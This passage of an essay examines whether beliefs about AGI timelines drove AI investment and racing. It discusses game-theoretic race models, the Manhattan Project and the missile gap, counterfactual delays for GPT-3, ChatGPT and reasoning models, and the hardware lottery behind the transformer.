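Meta's capital expenditure then rose steeply, from an expected $70–72 billion in 2025 to a forecast $135–145 billion in 2026 (Meta, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026 alone it spent $34.9 billion, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier, while its workforce shrank by 15 per cent. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) describes the squeeze on profit and cash. Free cash flow fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to slightly below zero a year later.

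It is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the change of belief. Meta's revenue also grew by 26 per cent, and Zuckerberg said the core business could profitably use much more computing power than it was getting. Comparing Meta with Apple does not isolate the effect of belief, because the companies differ both in what their managers believe about AGI and in what data centres would earn from their ordinary business. Apple could afford data centres on the same scale and has built far fewer, but it mostly sells devices and can pay other companies for their models.

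### Adding a rival

The 20-point gain in the example depends on what competitors do. Suppose two equal companies each have a 50 per cent chance of being first. If only one builds, its chance rises to 70 per cent and the other's falls to 30. If both build, each spends $100 billion and their chances stay at 50 per cent. When both think AGI is 40 per cent likely, 20 points are worth $160 billion, so each company expects to be $60 billion better off building than not building, whatever the other does. If both think AGI is 20 per cent likely, the points are worth $80 billion, which is less than the cost of building, so neither builds. Leaving ordinary revenue aside, a change in beliefs about timelines is enough to start or end this race.

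Competitors can also give up some safety to win, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much. Each team's skill at building AI is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety, builds AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

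A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. With an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and with an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows its own skill or its rivals'. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also lowers the team's expected payoff by ε/*n*, because the extra danger matters only if the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that number is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

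Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which each team knows its own skill and in which everyone knows everyone's. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
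| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, disaster is more likely when there are more teams and more enmity between them and, more surprisingly, when the teams know each other's skill. With that knowledge, the leading team can take safety precautions only in proportion to its lead, because a close second could otherwise overtake it by cutting corners. The danger falls in every case if skill matters more relative to risk-taking (a higher μ).

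Enmity in this model can come from a belief about what a rival would do with AGI. OpenAI's founders feared that Hassabis might create an AI dictatorship, so their enmity would have been high. But Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams are already racing and that the first AI will be extremely powerful, so their results cover how dangerously teams race but not whether they would have started racing.

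### Whether to accelerate

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the policy research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) analysed the choice of how fast to develop AGI. They call their model neutral because it can represent people who want to accelerate or people who want to slow down, depending on the numbers entered.

In one model of the race, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI, and it gets A while the other gets B. If they choose the same pace, their chances are equal. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of building AGI falls to *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control over AI, or war between great powers.

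Accelerating therefore brings a country an extra (0.5 − *x*)(A − B), and everything depends on whether this is larger or smaller than *c*. If A is 10, B is 2 and *x* is 0.25, the extra is 2. A country's expected results are then:

| | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 6 | 6 |
| Only this country accelerates | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |

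With a penalty of 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, whether the other holds back (7 instead of 6) or accelerates (5 instead of 3). Both therefore accelerate and get 5, when they could have had 6 by both holding back. With a penalty of 3, it becomes a coordination game, in which neither country has a reason to change course alone if both hold back or if both accelerate.

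In the second column, what a country should do depends on what it expects its rival to do. Accelerating always brings the extra 2, but it adds a loss of 3 only if the rival would have held back, since otherwise both countries suffer that loss anyway. Holding back therefore makes sense only if a country is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might be more dangerous than one, which would give a country more reason to hold back even if its rival doesn't.

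*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model, in which fear of coming second keeps players racing however large the disaster would be. In RAND's game, that happens only if each country is certain the other will accelerate. With a shared loss of 200, a country would have enough reason to hold back if it saw more than a 1 per cent chance that its rival would do the same.

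The countries in RAND's game also can't influence each other's choices. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. Suppose, using the payoffs in the first column, that the rival holds back 90 per cent of the time if this country does, and 10 per cent of the time if it doesn't. Holding back is then worth 5.7 on average and accelerating 5.2, so holding back is the better choice even in the prisoner's dilemma. This is true only if the rival can see what the country does before making its own choice.

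Abraham and colleagues model timelines by spreading the game over many rounds, each with some chance of AGI and some ordinary returns in the meantime. If a careful country earns more from ordinary AI than one that races ahead alone, restraint becomes easier the further away AGI seems, because the country expects to enjoy that advantage for longer. With a shared cost of 1 and a 50% chance of AGI in each round, the advantage must exceed 1 per round for restraint to be stable. If the chance is 10%, an advantage of about 0.11 is enough.

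Careful development may well earn less, though, since companies make money by releasing better models sooner. With the same shared cost of 3, if racing ahead alone earns 0.5 more per round, the formula shows that restraint is stable only if AGI has more than a one in three chance of arriving in each round. If AGI is further off, a country would be giving up income every round to avoid a disaster that probably isn't coming soon. A belief in short timelines can therefore favour caution as well as speed.

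The heads of two laboratories have described their position as something like the coordination game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models two firms whose research could end both firms' profits for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the time the growth in profit from continuing no longer exceeds the risk. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until disaster.

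Fudenberg and Koh then consider firms that would stop at once if their rival did, but suspect that the rival might be the kind that never stops. If the firms have little trust in each other, they always race to ruin. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to ruin, and with high trust, two rational firms almost never race forever. Two chief executives who both want to stop can therefore both continue because each suspects that the other won't stop.

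### Two races against rivals who were not racing

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the situation the same way. In at least two twentieth-century races, the rivals saw their situation differently, and the side that hurried was wrong about its opponent.

In August 1939 Albert Einstein and Leó Szilárd wrote to President Roosevelt to press for American work on an atomic bomb. After Hahn and Strassmann's discovery of fission in Berlin, Szilárd feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Roosevelt approved a programme in October 1941, which cost 0.4 per cent of American output in its most expensive year. In June 1942 the Nazi leadership decided against a comparable effort. It expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and it needed the labour and raw materials for other weapons. The Americans were still working on their bomb when Germany surrendered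 in May 1945, and they used it on Japan three months later.

The second case began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the first satellite, Sputnik. A report to the American government that November warned of a "missile gap". The US Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet missiles by about 1960 and thousands later in the decade. Daniel Ellsberg, a young analyst at RAND, worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem. He and a colleague did not join RAND's generous pension scheme because they doubted they would live to collect from it. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, all at one site, against about forty American ones. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been bluffing when he boasted that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages".

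These fears may have brought the bomb forward by as much as a decade, and large missile forces by about five years. Nobody can check these estimates, but it is hard to imagine the United States spending as much on either if it had not believed an enemy was ahead. The race for the bomb also helped create a real competitor. Soviet spies took so much information from the American programme that the Soviet Union had its own bomb by 1949.

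Two cases are too few to show how often people make this mistake, and people also underestimate their rivals. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about ten years to build a bomb, but it took four. Szilárd's fear was reasonable in 1939. The more avoidable error was acting for years on an old belief about the enemy without checking whether it was still true.

### Is China racing to AGI?

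OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can tell that their commercial race is real because they can use each other's products. It is less clear whether China is racing toward AGI. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may be concentrating on the most advanced models, while China may care more about deploying AI widely. If so, Americans who rush to beat China to AGI could be repeating the mistake of the missile gap.

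The evidence is mixed, however. DeepSeek and Alibaba have both named AGI as their goal, whatever the Chinese state's priorities are. The United States has also restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022. A country without enough chips to compete at the frontier might focus on using existing models, even if its leaders firmly believed in AGI. China's spending alone therefore doesn't show whether it has chosen not to race or lacks the chips to do so.

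American beliefs about the race already affect decisions. The White House's AI action plan of July 2025 stressed US leadership in the technology. Earlier that year, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI staff to work 60 hours a week because he thought winning the race to AGI required it. If Chinese leaders conclude from such statements that the United States is seeking a decisive advantage, they may start the programme that Americans fear.

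*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains conflicting views on what would make the race safer. Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe a rival's AGI can do, even if the belief is a fantasy. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how far the others have got, and suggests that a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners.

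The missile gap supports Kreps's point about information but not the one about speed, since the scare ended when the Americans got a better count of Soviet missiles. The effect of better information also depends on what it reveals. The Americans learned that they were far ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team can be more careful when it learns it has a large lead, but it takes more risks if it learns that a rival is close behind.

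### Goals with dates

OpenAI has turned its beliefs about timelines into deadlines. In October 2025, Altman told a livestream audience that OpenAI was working toward an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave March 2028 as the second date, according to The Information. By the following spring, building an automated researcher had become the "North Star" of OpenAI's research, bringing together work on reasoning, on agents and on understanding what happens inside models (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*).

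On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first deadline, for an intern. It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By then, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. But people had stepped in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and people still set the research priorities.

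OpenAI chose this goal, defined it and measured whether it had succeeded, so meeting the date is weak evidence that its forecasts are accurate in general. It is better evidence that a forecast can help to fulfil itself, because OpenAI, unlike an outside forecaster, can assign researchers and computing power to make the prediction come true by March 2028. If automated researchers do speed up AI research, everyone else's timelines will shorten too.

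Investments based on a belief can also outlast that belief. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its most capable model, Astra, for security reasons, and over the next week the share of its chips training models of that class fell by 59 per cent. Increased training of other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop. Zuckerberg had promised that Meta would use its spare capacity in much the same way. Once a company owns the chips, its staff will find something to train on them, even if its managers have become less sure about AGI.

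### Beliefs follow results

A determinist can reasonably reply that beliefs have causes too. Zuckerberg justified his July 2025 letter by saying that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, slowly but undeniably. Kevin Scott changed his mind about OpenAI only after seeing what language models did for Google. If technical results produced the beliefs and the beliefs produced the spending, then belief was only an intermediate step, and other managers who saw the same results would have done the same.

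This is partly right, but people can draw different conclusions from the same results. Suppose two companies are considering the $100 billion project with no ordinary revenue, and each will build only if it thinks AGI is at least 25 per cent likely. One starts at 20 per cent and the other at 2 per cent, so neither builds. Then a model does something that would be five times as likely if AGI were near. By Bayes' rule, the first company's estimate should rise to 56 per cent and the second's to 9 per cent, so only the first builds. After a second result of the same strength, the sceptical company reaches 34 per cent and builds too.

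Both decisions depended on technical results, so the determinist is right that belief was not the only cause. But the companies' earlier beliefs determined which one went first and how long the other waited. That hardly matters if such results come every few months, but early believers could make a great deal of difference if results come once a decade, or if the second result depends on the first company's spending.

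Belief is easier to separate from fact in the two wartime and Cold War cases than in anything from the AI industry. The rival's programme was far smaller than the Americans imagined, so the programme itself can't have caused their fear. A largely false belief about a rival can evidently lead a country to commit a large share of its resources. But both cases concern beliefs about rivals, and beliefs about timelines also depend on what AI can already do, which companies can test for themselves.

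Separating the effect of belief from that of technical news in AI would require comparing companies with similar money, chips and ordinary uses for those chips, whose managers had recorded their expectations of AGI before a result that surprised everyone, such as the release of ChatGPT. If the sceptical companies matched the believers' spending within a year or two, their earlier beliefs mainly affected the order in which companies joined the race. If they stayed out for much longer while remaining just as rich, belief influenced their decisions independently of the technical news. Comparing Meta before and after June 2025 can't settle this, because Zuckerberg's beliefs and the abilities of Meta's models changed at the same time.

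## Would others have built the same systems soon after?

If sceptical companies would have built the same systems within a year or two without the believers, the believers brought the race forward by about that long. This is an example of counterfactual delay, which is how much later a development would have come without a given person, group or decision. Nobody can observe this delay, so people tend to estimate it from the time between the first system of some kind and the second.

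The gap between the first system and the second equals the time the world would have waited without the first group only if the second group learned nothing from the first. Suppose a laboratory announces a new kind of model, and a rival working alone would have built one 24 months later. The rival learns from the announcement that the idea works, and perhaps roughly how, so it drops its other projects and finishes in six months. The observed gap is six months, but without the first laboratory the world would have waited 24. A fast copy suggests that a system was easy to imitate, but it is poor evidence that someone else was about to invent it.

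The observed gap can also overstate how long a rival would have needed. A rival three months from finishing may lose interest once someone else has published, or may finish and keep its model private. The second known system may then appear years later or not at all.

An estimate of how soon others would have built the same systems also depends on what one assumes never existed. DeepMind could still have learned from OpenAI's earlier models if GPT-3 had never been built, but not if OpenAI had never existed.

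### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a model will perform from the amount of data, parameters or computation used to train it. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu looked for such formulas in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained models on portions of the same data, roughly doubling the amount each time, which took the equivalent of about 50 years on a single graphics chip. In all four fields they tried, the error followed a power law, error = α × *m*^β, where *m* is the amount of data and α and β are constants for the task, so every doubling of the data cut the error by the same percentage.

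| Task | Exponent β | Fall in error when the data doubles | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising images | −0.309 | 19% | 9 times as much |
| Recognising speech | −0.299 | 19% | 10 times as much |
| Translating | −0.128 | 8% | 225 times as much |
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 4% | 36,000 times as much |

(The last two columns follow from the exponents, if the trends continue that far.)

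Twenty-five months later, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published similar curves for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They varied model parameters and computation as well as data, and some of the trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range. Ten times the computation, used as efficiently as possible, lowered the error by about 11 per cent.

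Both discoveries grew out of earlier work at Baidu, so the 25 months between them don't measure how long an independent group needed to rediscover the law. Kaplan and colleagues cite the 2017 Baidu study as perhaps the closest to their own, and Dario Amodei, who guided their work throughout, had worked at Baidu. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he recalls starting there in late 2014, on speech recognition, and noticing the effect of scale very early on. He was the first author of a 2016 Baidu paper on speech that already showed steady gains from more data, and one of his co-authors, Gregory Diamos, later worked on the 2017 study.

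Still, OpenAI was not the only group studying scaling in 2020. Kaplan and colleagues mention another group's paper, with similar predictions, that appeared after they had finished their work. The scaling law would probably have become known at about the same time without them. This does not explain why only OpenAI used the law to justify a very large language model.

The table suggests that a company that wanted better products would have spent its money on images and speech first, because language models improved least with each doubling of the data. Hestness and colleagues warned that language models would need far more data to become much more accurate. They also repeatedly ran out of chip memory when training the largest models, and their longest runs took six weeks.

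OpenAI's curves were just as shallow, but Kaplan and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion, that larger models would continue to improve. The curves predict only how well a model guesses the next word, and Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that someone still had to check whether better guesses meant better performance on useful tasks. To spend millions of dollars because of these curves, a company also had to believe that new abilities would appear as the error slowly fell. In *Scaling hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern describes the strongest version of this belief, that scale is the secret of AGI, as a radical theory held by a few pioneers. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he could not overemphasise how unlikely it had seemed at the time.

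Other companies were building larger models without that belief. Nvidia trained one with 8.3 billion parameters in 2019, and Microsoft trained one with 17 billion in early 2020, apparently as useful tools or to demonstrate their software. Companies that enlarge a model whenever the last one has paid for itself would eventually build something like GPT-3, but they would take longer than OpenAI, which was willing to go from 1.5 billion parameters to 175 billion in one step.

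OpenAI also used a partly mistaken method for scaling up its models. Kaplan and colleagues' formulas imply that a laboratory with 100 times the computation should make its model about 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times the data. Researchers later found that it should increase both about equally, by a factor of 10, which is the rule Amodei gives in an interview with the venture capital firm a16z. OpenAI could apparently have built a model as good as GPT-3 with a third of the computation. Its advantage in 2020 was its willingness to make the bet, since it didn't yet know the best way to spend the money.

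### GPT-3 and the models that followed

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. The most careful attempt to work out what would have happened without it is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study of GPT-3 and eight similar models. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after GPT-3. Meta released a model as good as GPT-3, OPT-175B, in May 2022 and let researchers apply to download it.

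Even the gap between GPT-3 and Gopher depends on which dates are compared. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, which would put DeepMind 14 months behind in training. The gap between publication dates is longer, at 19 months, because DeepMind waited a year to publish Gopher.

None of these figures measures the counterfactual delay, because GPT-3 influenced work that DeepMind had already begun. A safety researcher at DeepMind told Cottier that colleagues had started building larger language models soon after October 2019, for their own reasons, but that GPT-3 gave the organisation an extra push. Cottier concluded that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power to build such a model, but had not realised how useful it would be or how predictably its usefulness would grow with size.

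The gap is even less informative for Meta. Its team spent 78 days on OPT-175B, 33 of them on training, so most of the two years passed before anyone at Meta started. Waiting also made the job cheaper. Cottier puts the computing cost of the final training run at $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B. Much of the difference comes from newer Nvidia chips, which could be up to six times as efficient. Meta's engineers could also use software that others had published in the meantime.

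Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor its scaling laws, another group would have found one or the other about six months later, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1 to 18 months. He therefore doubts that multiple discovery did much to spread such models.

Cottier also estimated how much earlier GPT-3 came than people in the field would have expected. Based on the average trend in training computation, it would have been expected in June 2022, 25 months after the actual date. Because some models always run well ahead of the average, he also calculated a date that allowed for this, which was only 2 months after the actual one. A researcher who had trained large language models thought GPT-3 had moved other laboratories forward by about a year. Cottier gave these figures weights of 30, 50 and 20 per cent, for a combined estimate of about 11 months (0.3 × 25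 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12).

The calculation is less exact than it looks, because the weights are Cottier's judgement and the last figure comes from one person's offhand remark. But both of his methods give a delay of about six months to a year, and neither makes a delay of five years look likely. These estimates are for a world in which OpenAI still existed and had published GPT-2. Without OpenAI, DeepMind would have had less to learn from, and the delay could have been considerably longer.

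### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It combined an improved version of GPT-3 with training on people's judgements of its answers, and OpenAI had published both ingredients. Drago says, without citing a source, that most people inside OpenAI did not expect it to succeed. The launch is consistent with his claim, since OpenAI made the chatbot free to use online and called it a research preview.

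Two other companies already had similar systems when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google had announced a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021, 18 months before ChatGPT, but had let only small groups of outsiders try it. Google had more to lose than OpenAI if its chatbot invented facts, because its business depended on search. Anthropic, by its own account, trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It began offering Claude to the public in March 2023, after ChatGPT had made Claude less of an advance over what people could already use. This account flatters Anthropic, and outsiders can't check how good the early Claude was, but it is consistent with what the company did next.

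Without ChatGPT, the technology would have been delayed by about zero time, since other companies already had working chatbots. But those companies might have taken longer to show investors how many people wanted one. Google, out of caution, and Anthropic, out of scruples, could both have held back longer if no competitor had pressured them to release one.

Some companies were less cautious. Character.AI, founded by two of the people behind LaMDA, opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. Meta released a chatbot that August and a science model, Galactica, in November, but withdrew Galactica's public demo after three days of complaints about made-up answers. These releases make it unlikely that the public would have gone without chatbots for long. They also suggest that putting a chatbot online was not enough to start an investment boom. The chatbot probably also had to be free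 and as widely useful as ChatGPT.

Chinese companies quickly followed ChatGPT with their own chatbots. The Star's *Can AI give China the upper hand to surpass the US* (2023) dates Baidu's Ernie Bot to March 2023 and chatbots from Alibaba Cloud and Kunlun to April. According to Fortune (2025), Baidu modelled its chatbot on ChatGPT, so this was clearly imitation. But Baidu had been building its own large language models for several years, and could hardly have released a competitor within four months of ChatGPT otherwise. ChatGPT seems to have influenced Baidu's decision to release a chatbot more than its ability to build one.

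It is hard to estimate how long a company's caution about its own product would have delayed the boom. A plausible guess is six months to two years. The delay would have been near six months if Character.AI or another start-up had soon released a hit with general appeal, and near two years if Google had waited until a competitor threatened its search business.

### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Four months later, on 20 January 2025, two Chinese companies published models of the same kind, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5. TechRadar's *Why Baidu’s Ernie matters more than DeepSeek* credits R1 with matching o1's reasoning at a fraction of the cost. Baidu followed in March with Ernie X1.

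Both companies knew about o1, but they could not simply copy it because OpenAI had hidden the model's full reasoning and most details of its method. OpenAI had announced, however, that o1's abilities came from reinforcement learning, and that the model did better the longer it trained and the longer it reasoned before answering. That information was very valuable to a research group choosing between several possible directions.

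DeepSeek had its own head start, though, because in February 2024, seven months before o1, it had published a reinforcement learning method for mathematics that it later used for R1. The approach suits mathematics and programming particularly well because a computer can check the answers and reward the correct ones. Several groups had what they needed to try it and obvious problems to try it on, which was not true of very large language models in 2019.

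That makes a long delay unlikely. An estimate of three months to a year seems reasonable, but this is another guess, since nobody outside DeepSeek and Moonshot knows what those labs would have tried next if OpenAI had said nothing.

### The lag of open models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best models overall. Open models had taken about two years to match GPT-3.

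If the leading laboratories vanished, the world would lose more than their four-month lead unless the followers could keep up their speed alone. Suppose the leaders advance by one unit a month and have reached 100, while the followers, four months behind, have reached 96. The leaders would reach 112 in a year. Without them, the followers would take 16 months at one unit a month, a delay of four months. But if the followers owe half their speed to imitating the leaders, they would slow to half a unit a month and take 32 months, a delay of 20.

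Followers can read the leaders' papers, hire their staff, train on their models' answers and avoid approaches that have visibly failed. But a company that can copy cheaply has little reason to pay for original research, so it may be capable of more on its own than its present speed suggests.

A rough way to check whether laboratories are advancing independently is to count how often the usual followers come first. If five equally capable laboratories were working independently, each should be first about a fifth of the time. One that is always a few months behind is probably learning from the others, or has fewer chips. The short lag between laboratories is therefore strong evidence that none can keep an advance to itself for long, but it doesn't show how soon the advance would have come without the laboratory that made it first.

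### Was the computation waiting for GPT-4?

Barnett and colleagues claim that GPT-4 came about two years after the computing power for it became available. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that this happened around 2020, but they do not publish the calculation.

OpenAI has not disclosed how much computation it used to train GPT-4, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly 70 times as much as GPT-3. This would have cost about $800 million at the price per operation that OpenAI paid for GPT-3's final run, by Cottier's estimate, and about $115 million at the price Meta paid two years later. Nvidia's sales to data centres were about $3 billion in the year to January 2020 and $6.7 billion in the following year. On these rough figures, enough chips to train GPT-4 probably existed by 2020 or soon after, although one customer would have needed a remarkable share of them.

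This evidence supports a weaker conclusion than Barnett and colleagues draw from it. The two years are the time until the first company used the computation, and that company was OpenAI, whose willingness to spend is the point in dispute. Google designs its own AI chips and had at least as much computing power. Yet PaLM, the largest language model it announced in spring 2022, took only about an eighth as much computation as GPT-4. In December 2023, Google announced Gemini Ultra, a model it could credibly compare with GPT-4. That was 16 months after OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 and nine months after the industry had seen it.

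OpenAI also had a method for predicting a large model's error, which another company with the same chips might have lacked. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Without such a method, a company spending $100 million on one training run would have taken a much bigger risk.

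And sometimes the necessary computation has been available for much longer before anyone used it. AlexNet, the neural network behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, ran on two graphics cards made for video games. Many universities and companies could have afforded that much computation years earlier. The determinist can reply that few people then thought neural networks worth the trouble, and that by 2020 far more money and talent were going into finding uses for cheap computation. This is a fair reply, but it implies that the speed of invention depends on what people believe is worth trying.

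### Who paid for the chips?

Companies make chips because they expect to sell them, so the supply of computation available in 2020 was partly the result of earlier bets, not the outside force that determinists assume. Nvidia developed its graphics chips for video games. As deep learning spread after 2012, it also began to design chips for neural networks, and these made GPT-3 and GPT-4 affordable. Hestness and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that chip designers could use scaling laws to predict how much accuracy their customers would gain from a faster chip, which gives manufacturers a reason to build one.

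Before 2020, however, most of the people making those bets were not trying to build AGI. Cottier estimates that all the computation for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, cost about $49 million, less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales in the year to January 2021. Nvidia's other customers wanted chips for purposes like search, advertising, speech recognition and scientific computing. If OpenAI had never existed, they would have bought nearly as many, and the chips for GPT-4 would have been available at about the same time.

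This changed after ChatGPT. Nvidia's data-centre sales rose from $15 billion in the year to January 2023 to $47.5 billion the following year, largely because companies were rushing to build and run large language models. From then on, Barnett and colleagues' argument becomes circular. If somebody trains a model in 2026 soon after enough computation becomes available, this hardly shows that invention follows automatically from supply, because the companies in the race ordered the chips to train such models.

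### How long the delays might have been

| Development | Observed gap | Likely delay without the first group | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's scaling laws | 25 months after Baidu's | 0–18 months | Another group's similar paper for the low end, Cottier's estimate for the high end |
| GPT-3 | 7 months to a better model | 1–18 months, most likely 6–12 | Cottier's estimates, which rest on interviews, trends and judgement |
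| ChatGPT | 4 months to Claude and Ernie Bot | About 0 for the technology, 6–24 months for the boom | The first is documented, the second is a guess |
| Reasoning models | 4 months | 3–12 months | A guess |
| The next advance, left to open developers | 4 months | 4–20 months | The lag is an estimate from data, the range a guess |

The delays for GPT-3, the chatbot boom and reasoning models add up to between 10 months and four and a half years, a crude estimate of how much later today's systems would have come without OpenAI. The estimate is too high if late starters would have skipped steps, as Meta did when it built OPT-175B for a seventh of GPT-3's price. It is too low if DeepMind and Google became interested in large language models only because of GPT-2, since the estimates for GPT-3 assume that OpenAI had already published GPT-2.

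## Was there another technical route?

These estimates of delay assume that whoever came second would have built the same kind of system, a large neural network trained on vast amounts of text. Most such systems use Google's 2017 transformer design. If another design would have worked as well, the field may have settled on the transformer, much as offices settled on QWERTY, because chips, software and careers had been built around it.

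Hooker (2020) named this possibility in *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, and not because it is better than the alternatives. Suppose a new method needs half as many arithmetic operations as the transformer, and would train in half the time on chips designed for it. If existing chips perform those operations at a tenth of the speed, training takes five times as long as for the transformer, and a laboratory that compares the two methods on its own machines will drop the new one.

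### The wait for graphics chips

Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers invented backpropagation in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. The procedure calculates how to adjust each connection in a network to reduce its errors. By 1989 researchers had combined it with the kind of network that later transformed image recognition, but most of the field took another two decades or more to be convinced.

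Hooker blames the delay largely on the computers. A neural network spends most of its time multiplying large grids of numbers, which involves many small calculations that a machine could do simultaneously. The general-purpose processors of the time worked through instructions one after another and fetched their data through a single channel to memory. Several groups built parallel machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but most of these were better suited to the rule-based programs that then dominated AI, and too few people bought them to fund better versions. The popular programming languages, LISP and Prolog, also suited rules better than networks.

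Graphics chips eventually solved the problem, because they were designed for video games, which also need many simple calculations at once. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another group did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

This history is strong evidence of delay but weaker evidence of lock-in, because neural networks did prevail once suitable chips were cheap. Hardware was also not the only obstacle. Researchers were running neural networks on graphics chips by 2004, eight years before the result that persuaded most of their colleagues, but in those years the field lacked large sets of labelled images and convenient software.

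Hooker suggests capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to recognise objects from unfamiliar angles, as a possible present-day loser. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips built to multiply grids of numbers. She does not claim they would otherwise have won, and accepts that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

### Why the transformer suited the chips

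Before 2017, programs that handled text were mostly recurrent neural networks, the best known being the LSTM (1997) and the simpler GRU (2014). A recurrent network reads one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and updates a memory after each one. Each update depends on the previous one, so training on a passage of 4,096 tokens takes 4,096 steps in sequence and leaves a chip built for parallel work mostly idle.

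A transformer instead compares the tokens with each other directly, an operation called attention, and during training it can do this for the whole passage at once. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the passage's length. A passage of 1,000 tokens has a million pairs, and one of 10,000 tokens has 100 million. Long passages therefore require a great deal of arithmetic, but graphics chips handle this kind of arithmetic well.

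Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, tested whether the old networks could compete if they too could train in parallel. At each token, an LSTM or GRU multiplies its old memory by one number and adds another:

new memory = *a* × old memory + *b*

In the original networks, *a* and *b* depend on the old memory, so the computer can't calculate them in advance. Feng and colleagues made them depend only on the current token. Two steps then combine into one of the same form, because *a*₂(*a*₁*m* + *b*₁) + *b*₂ equals (*a*₂*a*₁)*m* + (*a*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂), where *m* is the memory at the start. The computer can merge steps into pairs, pairs into fours and so on, reaching the end of 4,096 tokens in 12 rounds (2¹² = 4,096).

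On passages of that length, a training step of the simplified GRU was 1,324 times as fast as one of the original. The practical gain is somewhat smaller, because Feng and colleagues wrote both in plain code, while the GRU most people use is heavily optimised. They then trained four models to predict the next character in Shakespeare and measured each model's error, where lower is better.

| Model | Error on unseen text | Training steps |
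|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.547 | 2,000 |
| Simplified GRU | 1.548 | 575 |
| Simplified LSTM | 1.555 | 625 |
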